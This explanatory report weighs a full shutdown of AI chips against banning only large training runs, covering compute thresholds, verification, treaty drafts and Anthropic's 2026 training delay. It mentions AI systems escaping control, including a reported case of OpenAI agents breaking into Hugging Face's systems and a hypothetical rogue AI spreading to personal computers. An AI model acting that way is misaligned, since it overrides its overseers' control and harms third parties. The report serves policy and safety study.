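# Shutting Down AI Compute as a Safety Measure: What It Would Cost, and the Case for Forbidding Only Large Training Runs

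## What it means to shut down AI compute

Shutting down AI compute means cutting the electricity to the processors on which companies build and run artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI governance discuss it as a safety measure for when an AI system is doing serious harm and must be stopped at once, or when governments agree to limit AI before they have a good way to check each other's compliance. Cutting the power prevents the chips from being used to make a dangerous model, but it also stops useful work such as answering customers' questions and analyzing X-rays. Many proposals would therefore leave most chips on and forbid only large training runs, which use more than an agreed amount of computation to make a new model.

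### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor made for AI calculations. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first sold for video games; Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, the buildings that house large computer systems. "Compute" means both the chips available for AI work and the amount of calculation they do.

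An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training is the process of finding those numbers. Chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its mistakes and adjust the weights to reduce them. Developers train a new chatbot model, for example, on text gathered from across the internet. The first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

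Post-training is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or add skills. For example, a company might train a general model on a large collection of radiology images. The report describes this stage as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive.

Inference is running the finished model, as when someone asks for a travel plan and the model writes an itinerary from what it has learned about geography, transport and food. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, although newer "reasoning" systems use more because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to the same report, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger training runs.

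Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The measure counts total operations regardless of speed, so a thousand chips working for a day do as many FLOP as one such chip working for a thousand days. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the safety report covered in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in a common number format, would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to do that many. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a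 developer must report a training run or may not carry it out.

### Why proposals act on the chips

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to restrict any of them. But people can share a method in conversation, and anyone who has a trained model can copy the file. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with power, and each step leaves something to inspect.

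A few firms design and own most AI chips, and few factories make the most advanced ones. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, an open database in which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the big designers' sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

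Outsiders can already roughly count the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026, and since the stock had tripled during 2025, the figure must be a good deal higher by now. Most of Epoch AI's estimates carry an uncertainty range that spans about a factor of two. That is precise enough to follow the industry but not nearly enough to enforce a treaty, under which a missing hundred thousand chips could be the start of a violation. Scher and Thiergart would track chips more precisely with a register of every chip's owner and location, inspectors who visit data centres and count, and cameras that show whether anyone moves the hardware. With a later generation of chips, servers at known locations could send each chip a signal and use the delay before its reply to calculate the farthest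 away it could be.

Nearly all advanced AI needs these chips in large numbers. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He said the shortage is what holds China back. This is one executive's account of his company's position, given to its investors, but it fits the general picture that a developer short of chips cannot easily make up for them with ingenuity.

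Scher and Thiergart concede that a lost or stolen chip is hard to find, because from a distance it looks like any other computer part. They still prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres, partly because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and partly because separate sites can increasingly work together on one training run. The rules must also define which chips count. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in American export controls, which is based on performance and on whether the maker markets the chip for data centres, and which excludes most gaming cards and ordinary processors. Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same result with fewer FLOP, so any FLOP limit set today will allow more capable models in a few years.

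### Full shutdown, selective permission and system-level stop

"Shutting down AI" can refer to quite different acts, and much of the public argument runs them together.

In a *full shutdown*, the authorities cut the power to all AI chips covered by an order or agreement. The scope might be one data centre, one country or every country that has signed. An inspector has to establish only where the chips are and that they draw no power, not what they were used to compute. The shutdown can be reversed because the hardware and stored models survive it. It also affects many companies besides the frontier labs, which don't use most AI compute (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*). According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), for example, much of Google's compute is unavailable to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other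 things.

*Selective permission* keeps the chips on for allowed uses and forbids others, above all large training runs. Most versions let inference continue, so the AI services the public knows would keep running. Proposals differ on how much post-training to allow. Inspection is harder here because permitted and forbidden tasks both draw power and may run on the same model of chip in the same room. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the paper by Scher and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that most chips that run AI can also train it. An inspector therefore can't confirm from the hardware alone that an operator's chips do only inference. Selective permission depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps to the rules.

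A *system-level stop* acts on one AI model or service, while everything else on the same hardware keeps running. The developer might refuse new requests, cut off some users, disable one ability, allot the model fewer chips or withdraw it altogether. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists these steps from a bill of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, so an order to stop a model would go to the developer, while an order to cut the power would go to whoever runs the building. Even this narrower kind of stop can be hard to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by pulling a single plug. And if a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall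 the copies.

### Emergency, transition and lasting agreement

Which of these acts makes sense may depend on how long the stop must last and what the authorities can check during it.

An emergency lasts hours or days. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give two examples: a data centre running an AI system that is no longer under anyone's control, and an attacker using AI for a large-scale cyberattack. In both, the danger comes from a model that already exists, so a ban on training would not stop it. The priority is to find the right machines quickly. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown technically fairly straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down at all, and they list switching off parts of the electrical grid among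 the methods for further research.

A transition is the period after governments have decided to limit AI and before they can check compliance. It might last months, though on Scher and Thiergart's estimates it could last longer, depending on which checks the parties insist on. Physical inspections and a register of chips would take less than a year and need no new technology. A tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the AI chip would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install in large numbers. Until some such check exists, a government that distrusts its rival can rely on little except the rival's word and whether the rival's chips are switched on.

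In a scenario that Barnett and colleagues call the "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders do nothing substantial until AI has become very capable and has done substantial harm. The leaders deal with the acute emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of compute. Barnett and colleagues write that this monitoring could mean shutting chips off completely or permitting some verified workloads, depending on how far methods for verification and risk prediction had advanced by then. Governments could therefore start with a full shutdown and move to selective permission as their inspectors learned to tell one kind of workload from another.

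A lasting agreement has no planned end, or an end many years off. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance says that a stable long-term moratorium would have to be lasting, global and enforceable, and that the agreement would have to specify which activities it permits and prohibits. Under a lasting agreement, any loss from idle chips recurs every year, and so does the temptation to cheat, but the parties also have years to build better checks than they started with.

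### The choice as Scher and Thiergart frame it

Scher and Thiergart imagine two governments, such as the United States and China, that have agreed to forbid large training runs but do not trust each other. Each could spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. The problem is how either government could show the other that it is complying.

Their method is to add up the hours a country's chips could work, leaving out chips that are too weak or too few to matter, and then to account for how those hours were used until too few remain unexplained for a forbidden run. On the figures used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second. An operator with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so it would have to account for roughly 97% of them before the remainder became too small for one such run.

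Switching off the chips solves this problem, because they then contribute no hours. Scher and Thiergart call this solution trivial, but they raise it only for "emergency or transitory situations" and call it undesirable even then. AI systems, they write, "could be creating large amounts of economic value or contributing to critical services", so turning all the chips off might be very costly. They look instead for ways to let permitted work continue. An inspector could re-run a sample of an operator's declared work on a computer that both sides trust. Devices attached to the chips could report on what they compute. Or the operator could divide its chips into pods, which are small groups with fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. Pods can still answer users' questions but cannot exchange data quickly enough to join in a large training run.

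Both of the passage's reasons against a full shutdown are conditional ("could be"), and it gives no estimate of the value at stake and names no critical service. That was reasonable in a paper about verification, where the losses from a shutdown were a side issue, but it means that the case for the harder option, forbidding only large training runs, rests at this point on a plausible guess. That option also has drawbacks, and the paper acknowledges that most of the methods it surveys need years of research before anyone could use them. Scher and Thiergart don't claim that large training runs are the only danger. They chose the size of a run as a proxy for risk because it is easier to define and check than "dangerous AI", and they expect it to become a worse proxy as post-training, inference and better algorithms account for more of what AI can do.

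In 2024 this was an exercise for a future in which governments might want such an agreement. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, the order in effect shut both models down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bills for an AI "kill switch" followed in Congress, but in October it was still unclear who would activate it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified, according to Frazier (2026) in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*. In November Anthropic chose to delay a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals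 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

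## The case for switching all AI chips off

Supporters favor a full shutdown because software cannot circumvent it. A chip without power cannot train a model or run one that has escaped its developer's control. A government can also check a rival's compliance without seeing the rival's code or relying on its word.

### Checking that a data centre is off

Scher and Thiergart list two forms of "emergency chip shutdown" in their catalogue of ways to verify an agreement. In one, the operator unplugs a whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies. They rate this as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. Outsiders could confirm the shutdown by measuring the site's electricity use, finding out what generators it has, and possibly using thermal imaging, since working chips give off heat.

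The measurements needn't be precise. On Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Suppose a site with only AI chips is supposed to be off but still draws one megawatt for lighting, pumps and security. If the operator secretly diverted all of that power to the chips, it could run fewer than 800 of them, and at 10^15 operations a second each, they would need about four years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Twenty such sites working together could finish in eleven weeks, though, so an agreement that covered many data centres would have to set a much lower limit for each.

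Unplugging a whole building also stops any important non-AI computing inside it, so Scher and Thiergart want AI chips kept in their own data centres. Separation would also keep power readings meaningful, because it is hard to tell much about the AI chips from the power use of a building full of other busy servers. They estimate that separation would take one to two years, so a government that has not started before an emergency will have to work with the mixed buildings it has.

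The other form of shutdown avoids this harm because the operator unplugs only certain chips or servers and leaves the rest of the building on. The operator usually has to let inspectors or cameras inside to confirm which machines are off, though readings from outside might be enough if AI chips need noticeably more power or cooling than the other hardware. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips cannot work without racks, cooling and networking equipment, so an operator has many ways to show that they are idle, such as stacking them all on a table.

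Neither form deals with undeclared chips. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points out that satellites can pick out the largest data centres and that an inspector inside one would easily recognise it. Small sites are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect that a state that already had the chips could hide a cluster of that size. Selective permission has the same weakness, but a full shutdown makes one part of the search easier, since any AI chip that inspectors find running is a violation.

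### The argument from readiness

Supporters of a shutdown can also point out that it is available now, while many of the more selective checks are not. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to five years to develop a system for re-running samples of declared work, and one to six years to develop a data centre secure enough for both sides to trust with that task. They estimated one to four years for chips that can run models but are useless for training them, not counting the time needed to make them in large numbers. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues still gave monitoring devices built into the hardware their lowest grade for readiness, reserved for technology that "lacks even functional prototypes". They gave their highest grade to data-centre controls, which include kill switches for chips.

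Governments could shorten these times. Scher and Thiergart think a national government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions in months and more robust ones in a few years. They worry that nobody will start until after a catastrophe, when those months may not be available. If two frightened governments reached an agreement in a week, they would have to rely on verification methods that already worked.

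The argument is sound for the first weeks of such an agreement but weaker after that, because some of the alternatives could be ready fairly soon. Scher and Thiergart estimate in one entry that the networking limits that divide chips into pods would be ready in under a year, and in another that they would take one to two years. Inspectors could also read the operator's code, which requires no new technology, although few governments would willingly show a rival the code of their best models. On these estimates, a shutdown might be the only workable option for a year or two. Any work on the alternatives since 2024 would shorten that period.

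*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* turns the argument into a standing rule. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into sites that an international agency monitors. Wherever the agency judged that it could not rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to power off the hardware, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

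More chips could then be switched back on as the checks improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar regime, with inspectors on site at first. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips would come later, partly so that the chips could be used more for safe purposes with fewer inspections.

### The Last-minute Wake-up plan

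In the Last-minute Wake-up, a scenario from Barnett and colleagues, leaders act only after AI has done serious harm. The plan for this scenario starts with emergency measures. The authorities would try to find the machines running a rogue system, for example by tracing its internet addresses. To stop it from spreading, cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms would verify their customers' identities. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would need circuit breakers to keep a failure in one part from bringing down the rest.

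Monitoring of compute would follow, with strict limits on training. If existing models were dangerous, the authorities might have to restrict post-training and inference too. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave personal computers alone, which is possible only while dangerous work needs a lot of hardware. Their plan therefore also bans research into more efficient algorithms and restricts the release of the most capable models.

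The plan leaves governments to choose between a full shutdown and verified work, and the choice depends on how well anyone can predict risk as well as on verification. Even perfect proof that a data centre is only running an existing model doesn't show that the model is safe, since it might be the one that caused a disaster. The case for a full shutdown is therefore stronger after a deployed system has done serious harm than in an agreement that governments reach before such harm occurs.

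Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, urge governments to prepare the legal powers, technology and institutions for a halt. They call this an "Off Switch" and want it to have several levels, so that governments could stop some activities without stopping all of them. They envisage a pause of months to years after an emergency, then a moratorium that might last decades. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who doubt that one is needed should want the ability to carry it out.

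### Calls to go further

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs. He wanted them to cap the compute anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and make no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have considered an exception for AI trained purely on biology problems, but only if it did not complicate matters.

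His language has changed little, but the policy he describes is now narrower. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he would call his book a success if it helped bring about a treaty "shutting A.I. down", according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he proposes that countries collect the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres and use them only under international supervision. This is a strict form of selective permission, because some chips would stay on.

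In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), AI safety researcher David Krueger proposes that governments eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, ideally under an international agreement with ways to check compliance. Governments could buy out the companies and pay a premium for chips that people hand in. He thinks this is feasible because the industry relies on a few key companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, with lenses from the German company Zeiss.

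Krueger wants the chips switched off mainly because he fears what governments will do otherwise. If the chips remain and dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, he expects states to drift towards mass surveillance or to bomb data centres in a panic. Removing the hardware early would leave governments less to monitor, although he would still have them monitor people who had worked in the industry. He concedes that the plan becomes less effective as chips and powerful models spread. He is less convincing when he says that consumers would give up little except AI because phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. The leading factories also make processors for those devices, and he does not explain how governments would close the AI business without disrupting the rest.

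A moratorium on chip production would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If they are right, a freeze at the start of that period would leave developers in 2030 with about a hundredth of the compute they would otherwise have had. Advanced chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, so rival states could easily check whether production had stopped. As a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium alone.

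Barnett and colleagues thought this might delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough, even without controls on existing chips, because the hardware for dangerous AI might not have been built yet. The world's stock of AI hardware then tripled during 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures above, and better algorithms keep getting more out of each chip. A delay of decades now looks optimistic unless governments also control existing chips.

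### Switching off, removing and destroying

These proposals differ in how easy they are to undo. Chips that are only switched off can run again within hours or days, so a government that shut down on a false alarm loses only the time its chips were off, but a government that wants to cheat can resume just as quickly.

Removal makes both harder, because someone has to ship the chips back, reinstall them and reconnect them. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It uses removal to deal with countries that leave. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, either hand its large clusters and chip-making equipment over to approved control or make them permanently inoperable.

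Owners can replace destroyed chips as long as the factories are running. The draft treaty allows destruction only under the agency's supervision and counts a broken chip as working until the agency certifies that it has been destroyed. Otherwise a state could report chips as scrap and keep them. Closing the factories would be the hardest step to reverse. Krueger argues that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the company's best chips and that only the whole team can do it, so a few years of closure might lose knowledge that nobody has written down. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling the supply chain as a way to lengthen breakout time, the time a country that broke the rules would need to finish a forbidden training run. Dismantling it would also delay everyone else if the danger turned out to be smaller than governments had feared.

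### Is the cost small beside the risk?

Most of these authors admit that a halt would have serious drawbacks. Barnett and Scher include slower benefits from AI among them and warn that false alarms could be costly. Barnett and colleagues accept that restrictions would delay some of AI's benefits, but they believe that many advantages of narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, would remain.

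They answer that the alternative is far worse. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It, grants that people would lose something if they could not privately own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. It replies that setting the limit too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, while setting it too high means that everyone dies. That is a reasonable defence of a cap on private ownership, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000 and few individuals have that many. It does not justify a full shutdown, which would affect everyone who uses AI.

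The case for a full shutdown depends first on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of human extinction is 10% if nobody acts, and that a full shutdown would remove nine-tenths of that risk. The shutdown would then save more than 700 million lives on average, and almost any economic loss looks small beside that. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would calculate about 7,000 lives saved, and might well reject a shutdown on that basis.

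A high probability of catastrophe is still not enough to justify a full shutdown, because governments have other options. If selective permission would remove eight-tenths of the same 10% risk, the extra benefit of a full shutdown is one percentage point. That is still about 80 million lives on average, and a person who accepted these numbers could justify a very expensive shutdown. But if selective permission would remove as much of the risk as a full shutdown, the extra benefit is zero, however likely the catastrophe. The size of the danger then cannot settle the disagreement, which is about how well the cheaper measure works.

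A full shutdown has its largest advantage before any checks exist, when two hostile governments may get almost nothing from a promise to do only permitted work. Each check that proves reliable reduces that advantage. Cost also affects how much risk a shutdown removes, since governments may refuse to sign a very expensive agreement or may abandon it early. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that the design of a halt must take account of political viability and preserve AI's benefits. A shutdown reduces the danger only while it lasts, and its cost grows every month, so its value depends heavily on whether governments use the time to build the checks that could replace it.

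## The case for allowing some uses and forbidding large training runs

The leading candidate to replace a full shutdown is a ban on large training runs that leaves the chips on for other work. Its supporters hold that the danger and the benefits of AI come mostly from different activities, so governments could stop one and keep most of the other. The case has four premises:

1. New dangers come mainly from large training runs.
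2. Most of the value that AI produces today comes from using existing models.
3. Inspectors can tell large training runs apart from permitted work.
4. Governments are more likely to agree on a cheaper rule, and to keep it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If much of the danger comes from models that already exist, a ban on new ones would not remove it. If most of the value of AI compute came from training, exempting other work would preserve little of it, and governments might as well choose a full shutdown, which is easier to check. If inspectors cannot tell the two kinds of work apart, an operator can train a forbidden model while claiming to serve customers.

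People who think catastrophe is so likely that cost hardly matters have a reason to prefer the partial ban only if governments would refuse a full shutdown or soon abandon one. The case therefore needs the premise about agreement to persuade them.

### Reasons to accept the premises

The fullest attempt to turn this argument into rules is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The team argues that developers make models more capable by using more computation in training and by finding better algorithms. Since nobody can predict the scale at which a model will become dangerous, the team concludes that governments should stop developers well short of it.

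The team say that governments must control inference as well as training once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that can do a large part of AI research. This condition matters more now than in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If they are right, AI models are already helping to develop new ones.

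A developer earns nothing from a training run until it releases the model, whereas inference serves customers immediately. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that current models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided that companies built more data centres to run them. He was writing about *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research. The columnist gives no figures, and his argument does not cover the value of the better models that a ban would prevent.

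Whether inspectors can tell training from other work is a technical question. The MIRI team does not assume they can, so its regime starts with inspectors on site.

The MIRI team cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in support of the premise about agreement. Its members accept limits on weapons and keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. The MIRI draft contains a similar bargain, in which only members could own or run large clusters of AI chips, and the coalition could offer access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. The nuclear treaty has 191 parties, which suggests that such a bargain can attract nearly every state. But it has also failed in ways that the MIRI team could not accept for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, left and acquired them too.

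A state gives up less by staying in the agreement if it can still run existing models. Under a partial ban, a state that secretly trained the most capable model in the world would still gain a great deal, but it might gain even more by cheating on a full shutdown, because it could then be the only state with working AI. For both reasons, a partial ban should be easier to keep.

However, a country that cheats would have a head start if it still had working chips. The MIRI team acknowledge that a country could break out of an agreement quickly if its chips still exist, but might need a decade or more if governments had decommissioned the chips and the factories. They still let countries keep the chips, as a compromise between effectiveness and what governments might accept. Chips that are switched off would give a cheating country almost the same head start.

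### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would inspect sites and keep the rules up to date.

Nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model or more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which would include any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither.

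The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times the compute these limits allow. The MIRI team cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, neither of which was the strongest model of its time. In a later summary with the same thresholds, MIRI adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Companies could keep running all of these models but could not repeat the training runs that made them. The team chose low limits because they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low, though they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

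Some of the definitions close loopholes. "Training" covers any process that optimises a model's weights, so a developer could not avoid the rules by calling the work fine-tuning or self-play. The FLOP count is the raw number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise arithmetic would not lower the total.

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would report its code, data and expected FLOP to the technical body. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The technical body could ask for data on the model at set points during the run and pause it if the results were alarming. It could also authorise special runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

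The rules on chips affect much smaller operators, because the draft requires clusters larger than 16 H100s to move to monitored sites. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It sets the same limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if fast links connected them or they worked on the same job.

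The coalition would also have to find the chips that companies and governments already own, using a combination of sales records, power readings, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. A register of only new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute, but the MIRI team argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Operators could keep running existing models at monitored sites, but, as in the other treaty, a site would have to close if inspectors could not rule out forbidden work.

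The draft also restricts research, which goes well beyond a ban on large training runs. The restricted subjects include ways to train one model across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to produce. Depending on the subject, the coalition could supervise or prohibit the work. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars would stay legal. The MIRI team admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think the restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI.

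The technical body could revise most definitions and thresholds, subject to the Executive Council's veto. In an emergency, its Director-General could change key thresholds alone, which would let the coalition react to a sudden discovery faster than diplomats could negotiate. The change would lapse after at most thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council decides unanimously, so the Director-General could not hold the United States or China to a stricter rule for longer than that without its consent.

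### What the thresholds mean in chips and days

A thousand H100 chips would take about 29 days to reach the forbidden threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and about seven hours to reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP. This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its rated speed, for a total of 4 × 10^17.

The same calculation gives these times for other clusters:

| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
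|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitored above this) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training forbidden above this) | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (all training forbidden above this) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |

The MIRI team say the limit of 16 chips would make an illegally large training run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be feasible. That is right for new models, because few people would spend five years on a run whose result would be obsolete long before it finished. The chip limit is weaker for post-training. Someone with 16 chips and a copy of a strong open model could pass the 10^23 limit in about six months without owning enough hardware to attract an inspector. Ten people with 16 chips each could do it in under three weeks if their clusters could work together efficiently over ordinary internet connections. Scher and Thiergart expect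 anyone cheating on such an agreement to try to spread the work out this way, which helps explain why the draft restricts research on how to do it.

The operator of a site with 100,000 chips could cross the forbidden threshold within a working day, so monthly inspections would come far too late and the site would need constant monitoring. But crossing the threshold would not by itself give the operator a frontier model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same site about 29 days, which leaves other governments some time to notice and respond.

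Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time. The MIRI team cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what took 10^25 about two years earlier and 10^26 about four years earlier. A single discovery can save more computation than a year of typical progress. The same research credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving by itself.

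The coalition could respond by lowering the thresholds, but it would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips as well. With threefold progress each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Soon afterwards inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the MIRI team consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their proposal restricts research to avoid this. If a government banned large runs without restricting research, the ban would weaken a little every month.

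### Allow lists and forbid lists

Governments can write a selective rule as a forbid list, which bans the named activities and permits everything else, or as an allow list, which permits the named activities and bans everything else. The two differ in effect only for activities the negotiators didn't think of. If someone invents a training method that makes models dangerous with very little compute, a forbid list permits it until officials notice and amend the list. An allow list blocks it from the first day, but also blocks a harmless new method for spotting tumours until somebody approves it.

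The MIRI draft uses both forbid lists and allow lists. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research on a list of restricted subjects. For training runs in the monitored range, the technical body would keep an allow list, the "AI Technique Whitelist", and developers could use only the methods on it. An unfamiliar method in such a run would also suggest to inspectors that somebody had done forbidden research.

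This mixture seems sensible. Small runs are numerous and mostly harmless, so officials would waste their time approving each one. Runs in the monitored range need thousands of times more scrutiny per run, but there are fewer of them, and delaying a new technique by some weeks does less harm than a mistake would. The weak point is the list of research subjects, because it has to describe dangerous ideas in advance, and the worst case for the agreement is an idea that nobody has described.

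The "pause button" paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah and colleagues, June 2025), relies more on hardware. It proposes tamper-proof caps on the FLOP a chip can contribute and licences that chips need to keep working, along with export controls and limits on chip production. A FLOP cap works like a forbid list because anything below the cap can run, whereas a licence works like an allow list because the chip does nothing until somebody grants the licence. The MIRI team would add such controls once the hardware is ready.

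### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

No government has imposed a ban of this kind, but in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed a large training run. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News reported that he was prepared to extend the delay if the work had not gone well enough by January.

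Smaller research and the business both continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had released two new models on November 9. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. This fits the premise that present value comes from existing models, but it is weak evidence because customers would hardly notice a six-week delay in a new model.

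Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It still believes that the company moved something, because Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Rival governments would want much better evidence than this.

In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Anthropic's 42-day delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's researchers kept working on better methods, which they can use when the run starts in January, and its competitors did not stop at all.

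A year-long ban should gain more than the roughly three weeks that scaling up this figure would suggest. Anthropic postponed one run, which can still go ahead at full size, whereas a binding limit would prevent every run above the threshold for as long as it lasted. Developers could then improve their models only through smaller runs, post-training and better algorithms, and the MIRI draft restricts those too. A binding limit would also apply to competitors. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a company that stops alone can gain the world little more time than its own lead.

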